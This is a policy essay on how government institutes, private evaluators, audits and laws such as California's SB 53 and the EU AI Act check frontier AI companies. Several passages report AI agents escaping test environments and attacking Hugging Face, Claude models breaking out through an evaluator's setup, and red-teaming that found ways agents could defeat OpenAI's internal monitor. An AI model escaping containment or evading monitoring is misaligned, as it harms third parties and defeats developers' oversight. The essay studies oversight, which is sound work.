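Testing second is a disadvantage because companies rarely leave much time before a launch. Suppose a company plans to release a model in 40 days, US agencies need 30 days to test it, and AISI needs 20. If they test at the same time, both finish with at least ten days to spare. If AISI has to wait, it gets only ten of the 20 days it needs. Its findings would be less thorough, and the company would have no time to act on them before the launch.

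AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and more experience of testing unreleased models with their developers, but neither advantage secured it a place. In Hood's terms, AISI had treasure and organisation, but the developers controlled access and the White House had authority over the developers. The White House did not need a legal order to exercise that authority. Anthropic appears to have complied with a request, three months after a directive had led it to withdraw its models.

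On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the companies did not immediately comment, and the reason for the reversal remains unknown. But the change seems to have been real. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) shows that AISI tested a version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November. AISI lost and regained its access within about two months, and the quality of its testing was not the reported reason for either change.

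### CAISSI and the White House

The US centre's problem was instead its distance from the people making the decisions. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

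The Associated Press reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its account, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics told the AP that the White House might politicise the centre's work, and that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

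Cairncross's office took part in the request to restrict GPT-5.6 and asked for models to be kept from AISI. If testers report to him, a serious finding could within hours reach someone with real influence over a release. But he would also have an interest in what the testers found, because their results could support a restriction he already wanted or embarrass a favoured company.

Outsiders could better judge whether testing influences releases if they could read the results. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The AP compares CAISI, which now only runs tests, with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

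The centre is also a weak organisation. Its director lost the job in April within days of starting, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It has a reason to want this, since a company gains little credibility from passing a test run by a body that nobody takes seriously.

### Institutes in other countries

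Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, again dropping the word "safety".

The network has run several joint tests. In the first, in late 2024, institutes tested Llama 3.1 to compare their methods and learned that small differences in how they set up a test could noticeably change a model's score. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. This work is useful because a company can dismiss two institutes that disagree more easily than two that agree. But the first test could not have influenced Meta's release of Llama 3.1, which came months earlier, and the network has no authority over companies or its own members.

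Closer cooperation happens between pairs of countries. In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings and good practice in testing, and the British and German governments issued a joint statement on advanced AI. These arrangements help institutes learn from one another, but they would not have helped in September, when AISI lacked access to the model.

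A study from November 2026 suggests that governments have generally found it easier to set up institutions than to carry out verification. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Most countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but did worse on technical evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had a reasonably stable capacity to limit what an AI system may do once it is in use.

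This pattern is unsurprising, because a minister can found an institute in a few months, while verification needs skilled staff and the cooperation of companies that are mostly abroad. The study relied on public documents, so it misses classified work such as the American hacking tests and may underrate verification in some countries. It was also a project of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, and its contributors included AI developers such as Alibaba and Baidu. But they had no obvious reason to exaggerate this gap, and the British and American record fits it.

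### A verdict on each institute

AISI has been effective on safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both credit government testers with specific changes, and OpenAI attributes several to AISI's reports. AISI's effect on whether and when companies release models is unknown, because no public case shows a company postponing a launch over AISI's findings. A single such case would change this conclusion, particularly if the company had already announced a date.

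In 2025, a finding by CAISSI's predecessor led OpenAI to repair ChatGPT Agent. The centre's influence since then is unknown. Its tests may have informed the White House's decisions to restrict important releases in 2026, but nobody outside the government can tell unless the centre starts publishing again.

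## Can evaluators who depend on companies for access act as a check?

Private evaluators have even less power over a company than government institutes. No minister backs them, and a company that dislikes their work can decline to invite them back. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outsiders at most frontier laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Evaluators can still influence a company if they have enough access to find a serious problem and can tell someone who will act on it.

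### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Outside assessors do three different jobs, which need different kinds of access.

| | Testing a model | Reviewing a safety case | Auditing compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Does the evidence support the company's argument that the risk is acceptable? | Did the company do what its own rules require? |
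| Access needed | The model, preferably with some safeguards off | The full argument, the data behind it and the staff who wrote it | Internal records, working systems and interviews |
| What the outsider can do when it disagrees | Report the flaw, and publish it if the terms allow | Publish a dissent | Record a breach, or refuse to certify the company |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that relied partly on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each letting METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning the models write before answering. That reasoning can reveal an intention that isn't apparent in the final answer. But a test shows only what the testers managed to make a model do, and a good result is weaker evidence of safety if the model suspected it was being tested.

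METR has also reviewed safety cases and publicly disagreed with one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such things. A reviewer can make this kind of criticism without finding anything wrong with the model.

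Auditing is the least developed of these jobs. Anthropic's yearly outside review of procedure comes closest to an audit. An auditor also needs the widest access, because the evidence that a company broke a rule may be an email or a gap in a log. If the company chooses which records to hand over, the auditor can confirm only that those records look right.

### What evaluators need from the companies

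Money is the most obvious source of dependence. METR has long said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits. In August 2026, METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Semafor reports that the investigators used $400,000 worth of credits from OpenAI. An evaluator that takes no fees can still need the company's help to do its work.

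The company also controls how much time evaluators have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. They collected about 1,300 transcripts, with roughly as much text as 10,000 novels. That was far more than three people could read in six days, so they used AI to analyse it.

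Staffing is another weak point because few people have the right skills. The METR researcher David Rein contributed to exercises at both Anthropic and OpenAI within six months. Companies may also want to hire the people who examine them, or buy the whole organisation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire declined and later became one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Goodfire may be entirely honest, but an assessor that could sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

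Companies have good reasons to control access. An evaluator with weak security can create the kind of danger it is supposed to look for. A letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, published by Rep. Casar's office, notes that in three of the break-ins by Claude models, the models had reached the internet through the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluator.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

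METR's most revealing exercise examined a safeguard instead of a model. OpenAI uses AI to monitor its internal agents for signs that they are acting against the company's intentions. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated how much of the agents' work this system covered and whether an agent could defeat it.

Rein and Kaufman had unusually deep access to OpenAI. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), they describe reading the company's internal code, its documentation and the monitor's instructions, and interviewing about a dozen researchers and engineers. They also worked under strict conditions. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, and had an escort on site.

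They found gaps in the system's coverage and several new weaknesses that agents could in principle have exploited.

The researchers could see much more than they were allowed to publish. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), the leaders of METR and Redwood, the researchers' own employers, received only a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted. METR had agreed in advance to publish only a brief account, and OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion". METR had no independent right to describe what OpenAI had removed, though it stands behind every finding it did publish.

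Keeping the full report private can help with repairing software. Publishing full details of a weakness before the company fixes it would help anyone who wanted to exploit it, and OpenAI's staff may have spoken more freely because the report was private. But this secrecy serves the public less well, because they cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a dangerous technical detail or an embarrassing one.

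#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI told METR that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) notes that METR had not evaluated that claim. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's findings "helped strengthen safeguards as we expanded the system".

The repairs count as an effect on security, but METR does not deserve credit for everything that followed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published a week after METR's account, describes a larger system with several automated layers and a human response. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But the company was already expanding its monitoring when the researchers arrived, and its staff had found one of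 the problems themselves. The Hugging Face attack also became public on the first day of the exercise, which gave OpenAI another reason to improve its monitoring.

An earlier exercise at Anthropic had a similar result. METR (2026) reports that Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security. He found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic repaired some of them. None of the weaknesses seriously undermined the main claims in the company's published report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model. The evaluator told the public something a company could not credibly say about itself, because an outsider had tried to prove the claims wrong and mostly failed.

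### What became of permanent access

In September, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Amodei said it would be permanent. A three-week visit would no longer fulfill that promise.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on 22 September OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers normally allow companies this time, but here the company being assessed also wrote the principles for its assessors.

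On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four participants: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and Transluce, a non-profit that investigates how models behave. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce likewise states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

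The terms are still better than those METR had in the summer.

| | METR and Redwood, summer | Apollo Research, pilot | Transluce, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three weeks | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Internal code, monitoring settings, documents and staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests and safety case documents |
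| What OpenAI can keep out of print | Anything it considers confidential or sensitive | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models it uses only internally |
| Can the evaluator explain how redactions affected its conclusions? | It had no independent right to describe them | Yes | Yes |

The Apollo pilot is much larger than the summer exercise. If its team of six works full-time for four months, it will put in about 100 person-weeks, whereas the two summer researchers put in six. The pilot is largely a review of OpenAI's safety case, since Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that no model tried to do so during internal use.

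Some of the restrictions could still hide important findings. Under a rule Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include its most capable ones.

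Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In a dispute, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which OpenAI has said can delay a release, will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

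METR's new work may fill a gap left by the summer exercise. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let METR reassess the monitoring system, which could show whether the repairs work. METR also intends to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It would set its own priorities, but only within the run and the access it had agreed on with OpenAI.

Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he has a point. The work may do a great deal for safety, but it doesn't make Goodfire a check on OpenAI, because OpenAI is effectively its client.

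Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but he does not think they keep Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI linked the pilots to the September accord and did not mention the promise. Anthropic made the stronger commitment but does not appear to have published comparable terms for permanent access.

### Does dependence keep evaluators quiet?

An evaluator with a damaging finding has to consider what publishing it might cost. Suppose publication is worth *V* to the evaluator's mission, future access is worth *A*, and publishing creates a chance *r* of losing that access. The evaluator gains by publishing when

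*V* > *r* × *A*

If an evaluator values publishing critical findings at 2 and future access to the company at 10, it does better to stay quiet once the chance that publishing will end its access is above 20%. The evaluator can work this out without any threat from the company. An evaluator that works with several companies has less to lose if one of them excludes it.

METR's record suggests that the risk of losing access after criticizing a company is sometimes small. METR said publicly that Anthropic's February report didn't support its conclusion, and Anthropic still let it carry out the November review of the company's summer models.

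This evidence is limited because evaluators do not disclose what they decided to leave out. Anthropic may also be unusually tolerant. A company that wanted a quieter evaluator could let an agreement expire, or offer the next evaluator a narrower task, without expelling anyone.

### Who could do the audits due by New Year?

The six companies that signed the September accord have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. The candidates include METR, Apollo and Transluce, which know how to examine models; security firms, which know how to break into systems; and the big accounting firms, which have long experience of checking internal controls but fewer people who understand how a frontier model learns. A team drawn from more than one of these groups would probably do the job best. OpenAI might argue that it has already met the requirement, since it presents its embedded assessments as part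 of its work under the accord.

The choice of standard may matter more than the choice of firm. Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Accountants who examine computer systems ask separately whether a control's design suits its purpose and whether the control worked throughout a period, often several months. The accord's phrase combines these questions. An auditor who reported on both could catch a control that works as intended but is badly designed.

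Evaluators have begun to write standards for themselves. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can use that description to judge how freely Transluce could work, but the standard does not specify how safe a company has to be.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues made the most developed proposal for AI auditing. They would grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much confidence an outsider can place in the result.

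- At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access to private information. This is close to what outside evaluators do now.
- At the levels above it, auditors see more of the company, spend longer there and rely less on what its staff tell them.
- At level 4, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that would expose deliberate deception. The result should be reliable enough for rival countries to base a treaty on it.

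Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and level 2 as an early goal for the leading developers. A grade would stop a company from presenting a brief visit as a full audit. The summer exercise at OpenAI had deeper access than a typical outside test, but it was short, covered one system and ended before anyone had checked the fixes. It would be hard to give it a high grade. The higher levels are mostly aspirational because nobody yet knows how to expose determined deception inside an AI company.

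### When the examined firm pays

Financial auditors also take money from the companies they examine, sometimes with bad results. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the following year, after hiding large debts. In 2002 the United States responded by barring auditors from most consulting for companies they audit, making independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, and creating a board to inspect accounting firms.

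The client still pays the auditor but has lost much of its power over it. A publicly traded company cannot skip its audit or treat an unfavourable opinion as private advice. An auditor who signs off false accounts also risks lawsuits and the loss of the right to practise.

Credit rating agencies had fewer of these protections before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell bundles of mortgages could ask several agencies how they would rate them, then hire the one that gave the most favourable answer. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The rating models were bad for other reasons too, but an agency that became stricter on its own would have lost business.

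Frontier AI evaluators are more like the rating agencies, because companies choose them, decide how much they see, and can do without them. Unlike a rating agency, an evaluator that takes no fees earns nothing extra from a favourable verdict, but it still needs companies to give it access again.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when this relationship changes. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors earned a fixed fee from a common fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several conditions at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who paid the auditors. But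 it supports the common fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for AI companies' supervisors.

### An early plan for a central body

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) anticipated many of these problems in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They listed only six known outside evaluators of the largest risks, and warned of perverse incentives, poor knowledge sharing, and evaluators' focus on extreme dangers at the expense of other large harms.

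One proposal is an international consortium of AI developers and evaluators that would decide which evaluations mattered most, accredit evaluators and assign the work to them. It would also reduce the number of agreements needed. Six developers and six evaluators need 36 agreements if each pair deals separately, but only 12 if they all deal with one central body. An evaluator could then criticise a developer without having to negotiate with it for its next round of access.

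No such consortium exists. The AI Evaluator Forum has taken on a small part of the work by setting minimum conditions for evaluators, but it does not assign evaluators to companies. The plan is also awkward because developers would belong to the body that organises their examination. The consortium would have to give them too few votes to choose their own examiners, and they might not join on those terms.

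### The term that matters most

Evaluators who depend on companies for access have been an effective check on some safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's findings helped it strengthen its monitoring, and Anthropic fixed weaknesses that METR found. Evaluators have also influenced disclosure, since the public would know less about both companies without them. No company has said that it postponed a release over a private evaluator's findings, so it is unknown whether evaluators have influenced release timing.

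The most helpful change would be guaranteed access for a fixed term of a year or more. During that time, the company could not withdraw or narrow access because of the evaluator's findings, and the evaluator could come back to check repairs. In the example above, this would reduce *r* to almost nothing until the term was nearly over.

There is also a strong case for better publication rights, but companies have already started to grant them. In the summer, OpenAI could remove whatever it considered sensitive, and METR could not describe what was missing. Now Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions limit their conclusions. OpenAI still has discretion over access. Changing who pays would help METR and Transluce less, because they already refuse fees, but it would matter more if the accord's auditors turn out to be ordinary commercial firms.

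A company would need some protection in return. An evaluator that leaked trade secrets or let a model escape should lose its access, but an independent committee could make that decision and explain it. Amodei has already promised permanent access, so Anthropic would have little ground to object to the principle.

In early 2027, Transluce plans to report what access it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected its conclusions. The report should provide evidence of how OpenAI uses its discretion.

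## Does the prospect of law do the steering?

Companies gave testers access to their models and signed pledges before any law required it, but they did so in countries whose legislatures could pass such a law. If the prospect of law (the "shadow of hierarchy") drives companies' behavior, voluntary tools should work better where binding rules exist or look likely. Enough rules now exist to test this prediction. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, the European Union gained the power to fine developers of these models in August, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

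### How California enforces a company's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, does not set a level of safety. It requires large developers to write safety rules, publish them and follow them, which Héritier and Lehmkuhl would call regulated self-regulation. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston told *Fortune*. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that has accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) records. It works like this:

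1. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.
2. A large developer publishes a safety framework and reviews it every year. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* lists what it must cover, including internal governance, independent assessments and security for unreleased model weights.
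3. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, the developer publishes a report on what the model can do and what its risk assessments found.
4. Large developers also send the state's emergency office a summary of any catastrophic risk they find in their own internal use of models. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* gives the interval as three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
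5. A developer reports a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
6. The attorney general can sue over a violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the largest penalty at $1 million per violation, scaled to its severity.

The public sees only part of what companies report to California, because the state legislature exempted incident reports and internal risk summaries from the public records law. The state's first yearly summaries of incidents are due from January 2027, so outsiders cannot yet count how many have been reported.

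It is also unclear how the state would learn of a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Tips may be scarce, since Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects.

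An employee who talks risks being fired. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* relays a report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. The law might not have protected them anyway, since it covers reports to regulators and employers.

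### The attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The reason probably lies in the law's definition of an incident. According to the National Law Review, losing control of a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law defines as a danger on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert safety controls, but agents that escape through a software flaw may not have deceived anyone.

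An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that late amendments narrowed the definition of some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. The narrower definition is a serious loss, because a state would want to know about an escape that hurts nobody before a worse one happens.

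Scott Wiener, SB 53's sponsor, had earlier written a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Wiener now calls the narrower approach a mistake.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 too, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request may have been sincere, but it also fits the theory of the shadow of hierarchy, because a company that expects a harsh law has reason to support a moderate one.

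### What OpenAI allegedly got wrong

The Midas Project has alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI denies it.

The first allegation came in February. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against a model going rogue once it reached "High" for cybersecurity. Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach that level, but the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had added the safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on proxy tests.

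OpenAI wrote the rule, decided what it meant and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. Before January, nobody could overrule the company on any of this, but now a court could. A judge would have to interpret a document that engineers wrote for their own use, though, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague framework.

The later, simpler allegations concern OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to match the new laws. In it, OpenAI promised to rate each new model's risk from tier one to tier three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports for the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July) or GPT-6 Astra (September). OpenAI had assessed the later models under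 its older Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project points out that the older framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the summer's accidents had just demonstrated.

OpenAI told *Fortune* it was "confident" that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. That might excuse a difference in format, but it seems a weaker excuse for a missing category.

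No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It later opened one into the Hugging Face attack, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announces that the office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) dates the state's lawsuit over the attack to 16 November. The lawsuit's title page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. However, California's unfair competition law lets the state sue over conduct that another law forbids, so SB 53 could still play a part.

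The California Department of Justice writes in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The investigation has already brought out this fact, which SB 53 had not required OpenAI to publish.

### The Carnegie review

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the fullest study of the law's first year. It presents SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and government can check what they claim. In the meantime, the law should produce evidence for better legislation.

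On that reasoning, it would be unfair to judge SB 53 only by whether it delayed a model. But the Hugging Face case counts against the law even by this gentler standard, because the law failed to compel a report of an event that legislators plainly needed to know about. Ziosi and her co-writers accept that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

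The study gives guidance on administering the law and does not score companies' compliance. Its contributors also have ties to the organisations involved. After finishing their work on it, one joined Anthropic and another joined the emergency office that receives the reports. Dean Ball, whose plan for private governance would give certified developers legal protection, was an adviser and now works at OpenAI.

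### What a violation costs

The smallest company subject to the full set of duties takes in $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so less than 18 hours of revenue would cover the maximum penalty for one violation.

For a leading developer, the fine is even smaller relative to the profit from breaking a promise. Suppose a company takes in $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, and a new model would add $10 million a day in profit. Its framework requires a safeguard that will take another 30 days to build. Waiting for the safeguard, as promised, would cost the company $300 million, while the fine for not waiting would be at most $1 million, even if the state were certain to find out. The state would have to prove 300 violations for the fines to equal the extra profit.

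The maximum penalty therefore depends on how a court counts violations. If each of the three OpenAI releases without risk tiers were one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million. If the four tiers missing from each release counted separately, the maximum would be $12 million. Both amounts are small for a company of OpenAI's size.

Small fines may still be enough to make companies disclose information, because a company saves very little by leaving a risk tier out of a report. A public finding that a company broke a safety law could also drive away customers or help someone suing it. But the fines are much too small to make a company comply when doing so would delay a launch.

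### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar in design to SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and they must report incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of California's usual limit. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The act also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

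The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its penalties were ten times higher than those in the final act. Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record.

Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by AEI, a conservative think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable defence of where the states began, but none of the three has gone much further.

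### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but left these duties in place.

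Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories must write a framework, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and in most cases get an outside evaluation. They must also send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody was hurt. That appears to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it is less clear how the duty applies to an experimental model that a company has never sold in Europe.

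Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must prove its compliance with the act some other way. This is an example of the shadow of hierarchy, set out in statute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the act. Meta did sign the September accord in Washington, which has no penalty. One company's choices prove little, but these are what the theory predicts if a company takes enforceable pledges more seriously.

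Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, 3% is about $1.1 billion. The company would no longer profit from skipping the safeguard if it thought the Commission had more than about a 27% chance of catching it. The Commission can also demand documents, test models, and order companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them.

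It is unknown whether these powers have affected any release. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and a company that fixes a problem after a letter from the AI Office may never disclose the fix.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no comparable federal law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

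The FTC's existing powers have some advantages over new ones. The agency can use them without agreement in Congress and without showing that a model nearly caused a catastrophe. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and then fine the company for breaking it. These orders can be drastic. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

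The same power is poorly suited to the most serious risks. A company that admits its model is dangerous has not deceived anyone, so the FTC would have to argue that releasing the model was unfair to consumers.

### Federal efforts to override the states

The threat of a state law is weaker if the federal government may cancel it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a long moratorium on state AI laws, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. His order cannot repeal a state law, but a company deciding how much to spend on compliance may now doubt that the law will last. If the company thinks there is a 40% chance that Congress or a court will remove a penalty before anyone can impose it, the penalty deters the company 40% less.

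In late September 2026, the White House announced its voluntary accord the day before Newsom's deadline to sign a new round of state bills. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance" at the time.

Whether overriding the state laws would weaken the threat of regulation depends on what replaces them. The Senate draft that would override them would also let the federal government block unsafe models, which none of the three states can do. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that Congress will instead adopt something like SB 53 nationwide and forbid states to go further. The group quotes Newsom as conceding that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

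### What changed when the duties began

The Seoul pledge explains when companies published their first frameworks better than the law does. Several companies published theirs to meet the pledge's February 2025 deadline, and twelve had one by December 2025, before California's law took effect. Fear of a law may still have helped, because the state's legislature had been debating frontier AI since 2024.

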